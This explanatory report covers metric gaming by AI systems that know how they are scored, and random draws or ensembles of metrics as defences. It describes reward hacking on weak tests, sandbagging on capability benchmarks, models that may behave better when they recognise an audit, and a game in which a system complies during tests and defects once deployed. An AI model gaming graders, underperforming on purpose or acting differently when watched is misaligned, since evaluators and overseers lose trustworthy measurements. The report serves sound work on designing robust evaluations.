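# Metric gaming by AI systems that know how they are measured, and randomised or ensemble measurement as a defence

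## Metrics, gaming and the two defences

Metric gaming means changing a score without a matching change in what the score is meant to measure. It has happened in schools, hospitals and firms for as long as they have kept scores. It now matters for artificial intelligence because developers use scores to train and compare AI systems, and the systems have become able to work out how they are scored. Two defences, both older than AI, are to choose the measure at random, so that nobody can prepare for it, and to combine many measures, so that gaming one is not enough.

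A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a score on which someone acts. The target quality is what the metric's designers want to track but seldom observe directly. For example, an examination turns a student's answers into a mark that universities use for admissions, but the target quality is the student's grasp of the subject. For an AI model, a benchmark might count the programming tasks on which the model's code passes a set of automatic tests, while the target quality is the ability to write software that works. This benchmark is a capability metric because it measures what the system can do. A health metric measures whether the system still works as its makers intend. AI researchers have proposed composite health metrics such as the Goal Drift Index, which measures how far a model has moved from its original behaviour. The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether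 a test suite, another model or a person.

### Goodhart's law

The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policy-makers use it for control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first. Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with inferences that fail when the rules change.

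The slogan covers several mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in 2018, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The regressional variant needs no misbehaviour at all. A metric is the target quality plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scorer also picks the luckiest. Height goes with skill at basketball, for example, yet the best players among very tall people are probably not the tallest. If the target quality T and the noise E are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the metric is M = T + E, then

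$$E[T \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, m$$

With equal variances, a candidate who scores three points above average is on average only one and a half points better.

In the extremal variant, the relation between the metric and the target quality holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. A slow resting pulse is a sign of fitness, for example, but a pulse of 25 is an emergency. In the causal variant, the metric correlates with the target quality but does not cause it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts to grade by the number of questions, so students ask questions that hold up the class. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims, such as a job applicant who learns that a program screens applications for keywords and adds those keywords to their own.

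Only the adversarial variant requires an opponent who understands the metric. Better data reduces noise, and a better causal model helps the teacher, but neither does much against an opponent who will study the improved metric too.

### Who does the gaming

An AI system's score can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure in a way that looks adversarial, even when nothing in the system represents the metric. Suppose a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and the tests check only five inputs. Some of the model's attempts happen to return the five expected answers without computing them. These attempts pass, so training makes them more common. This is blind selection, which finds flaws by trying many things and keeping what scores well. Best-of-K selection, which draws K candidate outputs and keeps the highest-scoring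 one, can find the same flaw without any training.

Metric gaming by an AI system differs from a developer tuning a model to a known test. The developer may train the model on questions like those in the benchmark, or try several versions and publish the one that scored best. In these cases the developer understands the metric, but the model may have no information about it.

A measurement-aware system, the subject of this report, represents how the grader scores it and uses this to guide its behaviour. For example, a model might infer from the files in its working folder that a script will compare its output with stored answers, and write to pass that check instead of to help the user. When the grader changes, blind selection needs many scored attempts to find the new flaw, whereas a measurement-aware system can adapt from a description of the new grader before it receives any scores. It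 can also behave differently depending on whether it expects to be graded. Experiments on reward-seeking test whether a system's behaviour shifts with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The cases overlap, since blind selection may well produce a measurement-aware system, because reasoning about the grader can help earn a high score. But they need to be considered separately when judging a defence, because uncertainty about the metric affects them differently. It can deter an agent that weighs its prospects, but blind selection has no expectations, so uncertainty can only change what it favours on average.

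### Inflating a score and deflating it

We should expect gaming to raise scores when a high score earns a reward, and to lower them when a high score triggers a restriction. For example, a golfer who wants a generous handicap plays badly in the rounds that set it. When an AI system deliberately scores below its ability, this is usually called sandbagging.

A policy dispute of late 2026 shows the downward direction well. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a metric for comparing their models and informing shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The developer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is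 the loss, also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) discusses the proposal and quotes its central paragraph. That paragraph proposes that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached some concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models enter a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 in log-perplexity.

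Models could reach such a limit soon. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, a further fall of about 0.03 would take about two and a half months.

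Under a limit of this kind, a developer benefits from a worse number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss is easy to game, by developers rather than by models. They need not intend to cheat, because once a number becomes a hard ceiling, as 机器之心 summarises the argument, it starts to influence sensible engineering choices. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes) shrinks towards the end of a run, add a second training objective, or switch to one that does not directly optimise this kind of prediction. It could also let the format of the evaluation text drift away from that of the training text. Each of these can make the loss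 look worse while leaving the finished model, after reinforcement learning, about as strong as before.

Kaplan argues that a developer loses almost nothing by making its pretraining loss worse, because customers do not buy pretraining loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument in the same terms. Kaplan compares this measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a finished model's results on many benchmarks. To look weaker on that index, a developer must either ship a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

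The comparison holds for developers but may well reverse for a measurement-aware model. A model that sandbags can deliberately fail benchmark questions and still use its full ability in paid work, which exposes the index to a risk that an honest developer doesn't pose. Perplexity is calculated from the raw model's probabilities, before reinforcement learning has trained it to pursue any score, so the model probably has less room to interfere.

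Commenters on Manheim's post disagreed about how serious the temptation is for developers. Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable" because a developer can surely raise it with almost no loss of the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivially easy for anyone prepared to sabotage prediction on a given dataset. Both therefore accept that deliberate sabotage would work. Kaplan's examples count against the more relaxed view because most of them fall short of outright sabotage and have an innocent engineering rationale. The concern is still a forecast about incentives, since no such limit is in force and no developer has yet had a reason to try.

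Perplexity can also diverge from capability without any gaming, so a gap between them is not always evidence of manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning explains the mismatch, because it adds ability that pretraining loss does not measure. A capability limit set between these two losses would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, among models with public weights, the capabilities index at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%), but was unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

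Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that scores vary with the data and with how text is split into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000 units, splitting the passage into 1,250 tokens gives a loss of 0.8 per token, and splitting it into 1,600 gives 0.625. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Davidmanheim warned that a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Several people correctly replied that adjusting for this is not hard, but without the adjustment a developer could move away from the limit by choosing longer tokens.

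Kaplan's post also contains a health metric, which the models themselves may have gamed. Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that had entered post-training together. Lower scores are better, and the scores fell as the strength of the pretrained model rose: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Kaplan called the evidence preliminary and noted that Fable 5.2 also scored highest on evaluation awareness, so it may have been more aware that it was being tested. Stronger models may behave better in general, or they may behave better when they recognise an audit, and the audit score alone can't distinguish between the two.

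### Measuring at random, and measuring many things

Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* is about managers, schools and regulators. Its advice on metric design is an early statement of both defences, and it lists the drawbacks of each.

Randomised measurement means drawing the metric, its weights or the test items by chance after the system has committed to its behaviour. If examiners draw one topic out of ten, a trick that works on only one topic helps one time in ten. Manheim argues that even when people know the metric in advance, uncertainty about its components or weights makes gaming harder and, in expectation, less rewarding. However, weights set by chance follow the real goal less closely than weights set by judgement, and people may find the result unfair or too confusing to work towards. Manheim distinguishes randomisation from secrecy, which becomes less effective as participants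 see who gets rewarded and infer why. Even an exam with new questions every year favours those who know the usual types of question. A third option is to choose the metric after the fact, but this gives discretion to whoever chooses and so invites corruption. Announcing in advance that a random draw will settle the weights at the end of the period removes much of that concern. Perceived unfairness presumably matters less for a language model than for a workforce, but the looser fit to the goal matters just as much.

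An ensemble combines several metrics or graders into one score or verdict. Manheim discusses this as diversification and aggregation. Adding metrics can improve a system even when each tracks the goal less well than the original did, partly because whatever goes unmeasured gets neglected. A school scored only on reading and arithmetic, for example, gains nothing in its score by teaching science or art. Different metrics also tend to require different behaviour, so raising one by a trick may lower another. But each added metric brings its own loopholes, which the designer has to find, and a complicated composite makes them harder for both designers and participants to see. Manheim's most important warning is that adding metrics doesn't fix a weakness they all share. Testing students in more subjects doesn't reduce cheating if they can cheat on every test in the same way. Kaplan's remedy for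 the faults of perplexity is close to an ensemble. It keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that Kaplan wants outside auditors embedded in the companies to verify the numbers. This is a safeguard against developers and would not by itself stop a model from sandbagging.

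The two defences are easy to combine. Manheim suggests assigning random weights to components that everyone already knows, so anyone can see what is measured and only the weights are uncertain.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can prove that a random draw or a panel of metrics removes a certain incentive or error under certain assumptions, such as that the AI model cannot predict the draw or that the metrics in the panel err independently. It cannot prove that these assumptions hold for a given model. Controlled experiments can test for cause and effect by changing only what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. These experiments usually use an artificial task, and sometimes a model trained for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

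Observing leading models in training and testing shows that gaming occurs in systems people rely on, but it yields only the cases that somebody caught, so a rate computed from them is at best a lower bound. Only field evidence from audits, school exams and vehicle testing covers decades, which is long enough to see a defence become less effective. But that evidence concerns people and firms, and a pupil may sit an exam once a year, while a model in training can go through millions of scored attempts.

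## Theory: what measuring at random does to incentives

Suppose an AI system can divide one unit of effort between two tasks, A and B, and its performance on each task is the square root of the effort it puts in. Its designers value both tasks equally. If they announce that they will test only A, the system puts all its effort into A. It performs at 1 on A and 0 on B, an average of 0.5. If they toss a fair coin after the system has committed its effort, and test whichever task comes up, the system does best by splitting its effort evenly. It then performs at about 0.707 on each task.

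This improvement depends on diminishing returns. Under the square root, the first bit of effort on a task adds more than the last. If performance simply equals effort, the expected score is 0.5 however the system divides its effort, so even with the coin it gains nothing by working on B. If B is also slightly harder than A, the system works only on A, with or without the coin.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a model of this kind, with diminishing returns, to an AI system. They suppose that the score drives a share λ of the system's behaviour and that the designers' real values drive the rest. They prove that the system still puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designers would want. If λ is one half and all the weights are equal, a system tested only on A puts 0.8 of its effort into A and 0.2 into B. Tossing the coin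 to choose between tests of A and B would restore the even split, but a quality that no test in the pool covers would still be neglected.

A system can also raise its score without doing the work. Suppose a trick adds 0.5 to the score on one metric and takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points. Against a published metric, the trick yields a net gain of 0.4. If the evaluator instead draws one of ten metrics at random, the trick raises the expected score by only 0.05, which is not worth the effort. A trick that works on all ten metrics is as worthwhile as before, and with these numbers a trick has to work on at least three. If the effort were equivalent to only 0.04 points, even a trick that works on one metric would be worthwhile under the random draw, and some tricks may take a language model almost no effort.

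### A random draw and a published average

It is tempting to credit this deterrence to surprise, but a published score can produce it too. Let the evaluator have n metrics, M₁ to Mₙ, all known to the system, and let c(x) be what behaviour x costs the system. If the evaluator draws one metric M_I uniformly at random after the system has acted, the system's expected score minus its cost is

$$E[M_I(x)] - c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i(x) - c(x)$$

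The right-hand side is also what the system would maximise if the evaluator published the average of all n metrics. A system that maximises its expected score therefore behaves the same way in both cases. With ten metrics, the narrow trick adds 0.05 to both the published average and the expected score under the draw. The deterrent comes from counting the other nine metrics.

The main reason to prefer a random draw is that it takes less work. Running one test instead of ten gives the same incentive with a tenth of the work, but the score is noisier. A system that scores 1 on five metrics and 0 on the other five has a published average of 0.5, but a single draw gives it either 0 or 1. This noise is a serious problem for a leaderboard but matters less in reinforcement learning, where it averages out over many scored attempts. A single draw and the full average are also roughly equivalent under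 blind selection, because training strengthens whatever scores well on average.

The equivalence fails if the system is risk-averse, if its reward depends on a pass mark, or if it does not know which metrics are in the pool. Economists and computer scientists have modelled all three cases, and randomness is not always better.

### Spreading an incentive too thinly

Even where the equivalence holds, a draw can make behaviour worse, because it spreads a fixed incentive over more tasks. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, analysed the problem for exams. A course has n items and the exam has m questions, each on a different item. Learning an item costs the student V, and each question on an unlearned item costs K in lost prospects. If the teacher announces the questions, the student learns those m items as long as V is less than K, and learns nothing else. If the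 teacher keeps them secret, each item comes up with probability m/n, so the expected penalty for skipping it is (m/n)K. The student learns everything if V is below that figure and nothing if V is above it. Hence

- secrecy wins when V < (m/n)K;
- announcing the questions wins when (m/n)K < V < K.

With 100 items, 10 questions and a penalty of 0.5, the dividing line is 0.05. If learning an item takes 0.03 units of effort, the student learns all 100 under secrecy and only 10 after an announcement. If it takes 0.2, the student learns none under secrecy and still learns 10 after an announcement. Lazear compares this to speeding. A city with few police may deter more speeding by publishing their locations, because drivers who don't know them will risk speeding everywhere.

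The teacher can also announce a shorter syllabus and draw the questions from it. At a learning cost of 0.2, a syllabus of 24 items raises the expected penalty for each unlearned item to about 0.208, so the student learns all 24, more than under full secrecy or full disclosure. Lazear's real-world example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80 over the July 4 weekend of 2004.

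When some items are harder to learn than others, the best policy depends on the mix of hard and easy items. Lazear lets the learning cost, V, vary between 0 and 1, with the same 100 items, 10 questions and penalty. If most items are hard (a density of 2V), students learn 2.5 items on average when the questions are announced and 0.25 when they are secret. If most are easy (a density of 2 − 2V), they learn 7.5 when the questions are announced and 9.75 when they are secret. The journal version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), concludes more generally that incentives need to be concentrated on those whose costs of action are high.

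For an AI system, drawing metrics at random therefore weakens the incentive for narrow honest work as much as for narrow tricks. If real improvement on one metric adds 0.5 points to that score and takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points, it also stops being worthwhile when the evaluator draws one metric in ten, because the expected gain falls to 0.05. The draw favours anything that raises many metrics at once, whether broad ability or a trick that fools every grader. An evaluator could multiply the reward by ten to restore the incentive for honest work, but this would also make the narrow trick worthwhile again.

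### Risk aversion and hidden weights

A risk-averse system responds differently to a random draw than to a published average, because only the draw makes its score uncertain. Suppose its score on task A equals the effort it puts into A, and its score on task B equals half the effort it puts into B. A system that maximises its expected score works only on A, whether a coin toss picks which task counts or the two scores are averaged. Now suppose the system values a score of s at √s, so that it prefers a guaranteed score to a gamble with the same average. Under the coin toss, it puts two-thirds of its effort into A and one-third into B. Under the published average, its score is certain, so it still works only on A.

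Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) developed this idea for employment in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. They trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would test. In their model a worker has two tasks, one of which takes λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which takes less. The employer tosses a coin to decide which task's results earn the full rate β, and pays for the other at k times that rate, with k between −1 and 1. The worker knows these terms but not how the coin will fall.

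A risk-neutral worker acts exactly as if the employer had published equal weights, and works only on the cheaper task. A worker whose risk aversion r is high enough works on both, and the gap between the larger effort and the smaller one is

$$e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}$$

For example, when λ = 1.5, β = 1 and k = 0, a worker with risk aversion r = 4 puts 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the other. Doubling r to 8 brings the two efforts closer together, to 0.19 and 0.14.

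Hidden weights expose the worker to extra risk, which the employer has to pay for. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is always better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for the easier task. Even when none of these conditions holds, hidden weights are not always better. They are provably better in three limiting cases, provided the employer values balance enough. In the first, the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. In the second, the worker is very risk-averse and the employer can measure results with little noise. In the third, the errors in the two measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated.

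The comparison so far is only between hidden weights and published pay that is linear in results. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear published contract could give the worker the same incentives for less money, but they set such contracts aside because they are complicated to describe and hard for workers to understand. That objection is much weaker for AI. A developer who wants balance can publish the average of the square roots of the two results as the score. A risk-neutral system then splits its effort two-thirds to one-third, as the risk-averse system did under the coin toss. There is also little reason to expect an AI system to be risk-averse, since standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. Hiding the weights from an AI system that knows all the metrics therefore probably achieves little that a good published formula would not, except that the developer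 doesn't have to run every test.

### Pass marks and yes-or-no decisions

When the reward depends on reaching a pass mark, choosing metrics at random can help a system that games them. A system that can fool only eight of ten metrics will never pass all ten. If the evaluator instead makes three independent draws and requires a pass on each, the system gets through with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Drawing three different metrics only reduces this to 0.467, and it takes eight different metrics to bring it down to about 2%. Sampling works far better against a system that can fool only two of the ten, which passes three independent draws with probability 0.008. Where a single failure should be disqualifying, as with a safety requirement, an evaluator who can run every test should do so.

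Randomness does better than a fixed rule when the evaluator can't make the fixed rule strict enough. Computer scientists study this as part of strategic classification, in which an evaluator announces a rule for accepting applicants, and applicants can spend effort or money to change the features the rule uses. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the features, from improvement, which also changes the applicant's real quality. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers only gaming.

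In the simplest example, half the applicants have a feature of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a feature of 2 and are qualified. The effort of changing a 1 to a 2 is equal to half the value of acceptance. If the evaluator accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant changes to a 2 and is accepted, so the rule is right in 50% of cases. No fixed rule does better. But if the evaluator accepts all 2s and accepts 1s with probability 0.5, changing raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5. The gain then equals the effort, so nobody changes. The rule is right about all the 2s and half the 1s, an accuracy of 75%.

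If moving takes effort equal to a fraction c of the value of acceptance, the best randomised rule in this example has an accuracy of (1 + c)/2. When c is 0.1, the accuracy is 55%, hardly better than a fixed rule. This is discouraging for AI, where gaming may well take little effort.

Randomness is useful here because the decision is all or nothing. An evaluator who could award half credit would get the same behaviour by publishing half credit for a 1, as the equivalence implies. Randomness also helps because the evaluator can't raise the bar. In another example from Braverman and Garg, features run from 1 to 100, applicants at 50 or above are qualified, and each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A published bar of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because applicants below 50 would need at least three more points and so wouldn't gain by trying. However, the qualified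 applicants at 50 and 51 have to put in pointless effort to reach 52. A benchmark on which the best systems already score close to 100% is more like the two-feature example, since its designers can't raise the bar much further.

Braverman and Garg also prove that, among the rules that maximise accuracy minus the effort qualified applicants waste, there is always one that gives nobody a reason to change their feature, because the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the effort of changing it. Their proof assumes that there is a single feature and that the evaluator knows how much effort changing it takes.

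The evaluator then has a reason to cheat. If no applicant in the two-feature example has gamed the rule, the evaluator can see who is qualified, and would reach 100% accuracy by dropping the lottery and rejecting every 1. Applicants who expect this will go back to gaming. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness, so the evaluator must be able to commit to the draw. Hidden weights on a worker's pay are more robust to this problem. Ederer and colleagues find that the worker behaves the same way when the employer chooses the odds at the same time as the worker chooses efforts, and balances effort even more when the employer picks the pay rule after seeing the results.

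Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the argument to any number of features, with a fresh draw for each applicant. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a draw with one possible outcome. They argue that it is strictly better when the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that no single response can game at once. They assume in their proof that a rule becomes more accurate when applicants respond to it less well. This may not hold when qualified applicants also have to adjust, like those who must climb from 50 to 52, because a draw may discourage them too.

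### A pool the developer does not know

Hiding the pool can make a developer prepare for tests that the evaluator does not have, which no published average can do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer. A finite set of tasks matters to society, and each task has a social relevance μ, which can be read as the chance that it comes up in real use. Each player knows of only some of these tasks. The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing test tasks. The developer sees both and picks a model. The evaluator then makes any random draw and posts the score. The developer wants a high score, and the evaluator wants high average performance over all the tasks, weighted by μ.

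Truong and colleagues first prove that any fixed published test can fail if the evaluator doesn't know every task. A model that does not get the top score on the test could still be the best model for society if it is good enough at one more task that the test leaves out. The developer would still pick a model that tops the test, and society would be worse off. The theorem shows that every fixed test fails for some possible set of tasks, but not that it fails for the tasks that actually exist. The same construction would also make a random test fail if the developer had never thought of the extra task.

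A random draw helps when the developer thinks the evaluator might test tasks that are not in its collection. In the mechanism that Truong and colleagues study, the evaluator draws one task from its private collection and scores the model on it. The developer's best response is to maximise average performance weighted by π, its belief about how likely each task is to appear. This is the earlier equivalence, except that the developer's beliefs replace a known pool. If the developer thinks the evaluator might test medical advice in Swahili, it has a reason to work on that even if the evaluator has no such test.

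The loss to society depends on how far those beliefs are from social relevance:

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_f |\mu(f) - \pi(f)|$$

Here B is the largest possible difference in performance between any two models on a single task. The result holds because the developer has picked the best model according to its beliefs, so another model can be better for society only to the extent that averages weighted by π differ from averages weighted by μ. The distance TV limits that difference.

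Society can lose at most B, whichever model is chosen, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 1/4. A developer unaware of tasks that make up a quarter of real use is already at that distance. A tighter version of the argument reduces the factor of 4 to 2, but the bound is still uninformative once the distance reaches 1/2.

The loss can still be small when the bound is empty. In the square-root example, where B is 1, suppose the developer believes that the coin will land on A 75% of the time. The distance is then 1/4, and the developer puts 0.9 of the effort into A. Average performance falls from 0.707 to 0.632, a loss of about 0.07, while the bound on the loss is 1.

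Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions, and represented a model as a limited budget divided among those skills. The evaluator had tasks for only four of the skills. With a published test, the developer's model stayed well short of the social optimum however many of those tasks the evaluator released. With the random draw, the model came close to the optimum, but only if the developer knew of nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks. They trained no real models, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not test whether developers behave this way.

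*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, reports a more mixed result from a broader simulation of the AI market, in which language models played some of the strategic actors. In that simulation, moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

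The evaluation game also assumes that a better score on a task always reflects better performance on it, so the results apply to narrow preparation and not to models that fool the grader. They cover only a single test, before the developer can learn about the pool from past draws.

### When the player is the AI system

The player in this game is a company choosing a model. Several more conditions must hold before the result applies to the AI system itself.

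One assumption, which Wang and Huang state explicitly, is that the system acts as if it maximises its expected score. They don't require the system to calculate anything, only that some objective of the right form would explain its choices. They suggest checking this by varying the system's budget and how much of it each kind of effort uses, and seeing whether its choices stay consistent.

The system must also have beliefs about tests it has never seen. If a training run draws from 90 tasks, blind selection rewards performance on those 90, and hiding the list adds no pressure to do well on anything else. Only a measurement-aware system that believes other tests might exist could prepare for tests that don't.

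Timing is a bigger obstacle. A developer finishes the model before the evaluator draws the test, but the model reads each question before it answers, so drawing questions at random doesn't stop the model from tailoring its behaviour to each one. To deter the model, the evaluator has to randomise something the model cannot see when it acts, such as which of several graders will score the answer.

Finally, the system must be unable to tell a test from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game played by an AI system. The evaluator tests one copy of the system, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy a second copy. A misaligned system receives a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and defects, and 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy it.

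Suppose an evaluator deploys a system only after it complies in a test, and the system gets a payoff of 1 if it defects once deployed and 0 otherwise. If the system can't tell testing from deployment, it has to defect with the same probability p in both, so its expected payoff is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If the system has to pass nine tests instead of one, its best p falls to 1/10 and its expected payoff to about 0.04. A system that recognises the tests can comply in all nine, defect once deployed, and get the payoff of 1.

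## Theory: why randomness wears out and when secrecy backfires

The argument for a hidden pool of tests covered a single round, in which developers who don't know the pool have a reason to prepare broadly. But evaluators usually test more than once. A leaderboard might post new scores every week, and developers learn something from each round about what the evaluator tends to test. As they learn more, they have less reason to prepare broadly.

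Truong and colleagues extend their evaluation game to cover it. In each round the developer picks a model, the evaluator draws k tasks from its private collection, and the developer sees both the average score and the tasks. The developer then updates its belief about what the evaluator tests and picks a new model.

Suppose that |F| tasks matter to society, and that the developer starts out believing that the evaluator draws tasks in proportion to their social relevance μ. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is a weighted average of the old one and the frequencies p̂ that it has observed:

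$$\pi_t = \frac{|F|}{m+|F|}\,\mu + \frac{m}{m+|F|}\,\hat p$$

The belief can therefore have moved at most a distance of m/(m + |F|) from μ. Substituting this into the bound for a single round gives

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where B is still the largest possible difference in performance between two models on one task.

With 400 tasks and B = 1, drawing one task a round limits society's loss to 0.01 after the first round and 0.10 after the tenth. Drawing eight a round raises these limits to 0.08 and 0.67. Society can never lose more than B, so the bound becomes uninformative once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist, about 133 here. That takes 134 rounds at one task a round and 17 at eight. With the tighter factor of 2 instead of 4, the bound stays informative until the developer has seen 400 tasks, which takes 50 rounds at eight a round.

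These figures depend on how firmly the developer holds its initial belief. The |F| in the denominator means the developer gives this belief as much weight as 400 observed tasks. A developer who gave it only as much weight as 30 tasks would exhaust the bound after 10 tasks.

The bound also describes the worst case. Leakage does harm only if the evaluator's collection is unrepresentative, because the developer learns to exploit the evaluator's blind spots. A developer who discovered that the evaluator tests everything in proportion to its relevance would still have every reason to prepare broadly.

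A draw from a public pool with known odds does not wear out in this way. If ten metrics are public and the evaluator rolls a fair ten-sided die, a thousand past rolls don't help anyone predict the next one, so the deterrent against narrow tricks lasts. The incentive to prepare for tests outside the pool does wear out, because it depends on the developer not knowing where the pool ends.

### Noise, leakage and correction

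Drawing fewer tasks slows the leakage but makes the score noisier. If a model's scores vary across tasks with standard deviation σ, the average of k scores has a variance of about σ²/k. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.3 for one task and about 0.11 for eight. Reducing it to 0.03 can take 100 tasks, and two rounds of that size would reach the bound.

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep correcting which kinds of task it tests. New questions of the same kinds would not be enough, because the developer has already learned which kinds come up. In their model, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage before each round, with larger gaps easier to find, and shifts a fraction ρ of its testing towards tasks near that gap. Real evaluators might find gaps through user complaints, incident reports or audits of which languages and subjects their tests cover.

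Correction makes old observations go stale. Each round a fraction ρ of what the developer has learned goes out of date while k new observations arrive, so the number of useful observations levels off at k/ρ. Putting k/ρ in place of m turns m/(m + |F|) into k/(k + ρ|F|). Truong and colleagues drop the factor 4B at this point and add the variance of the score, which gives a cost per round of

$$L(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k}{\rho|F| + k}$$

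The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, that is, where σ²/k² = ρ|F|/(ρ|F| + k)². Taking square roots and solving for k gives the best sample size:

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|} - \sigma}$$

With σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, ρ|F| is 40 and k* is 12/(6.32 − 0.3), or about two tasks a round. The cost is 0.093 at two tasks, compared with 0.114 at one and 0.178 at eight.

The formula holds only if ρ|F| is greater than σ². Below that threshold, the evaluator corrects so slowly that the developer will learn the collection however few tasks the evaluator draws, so the evaluator might as well draw as many as it can to reduce the noise. Above the threshold, k* grows roughly as σ√(ρ|F|), so an evaluator who corrects four times as fast can draw about twice as many tasks.

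An evaluator shouldn't take the figure of 2 literally, because it depends on how much they care about variance relative to lost performance. The formula adds the two, even though variance is measured in squared points and lost performance in points. Restoring the factor of 4, with B = 1, lowers k* to about 1. Counting noise ten times as heavily raises it to about 7.

Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of this game with the eight MMLU-Pro skills from their one-round simulation. Society cared about 400 tasks, and the evaluator started with 90 of them, which again used only four of the skills. Without correction, the loss grew from round to round, and it grew faster when k was larger. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from drawing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues point out is what many benchmarks do by default.

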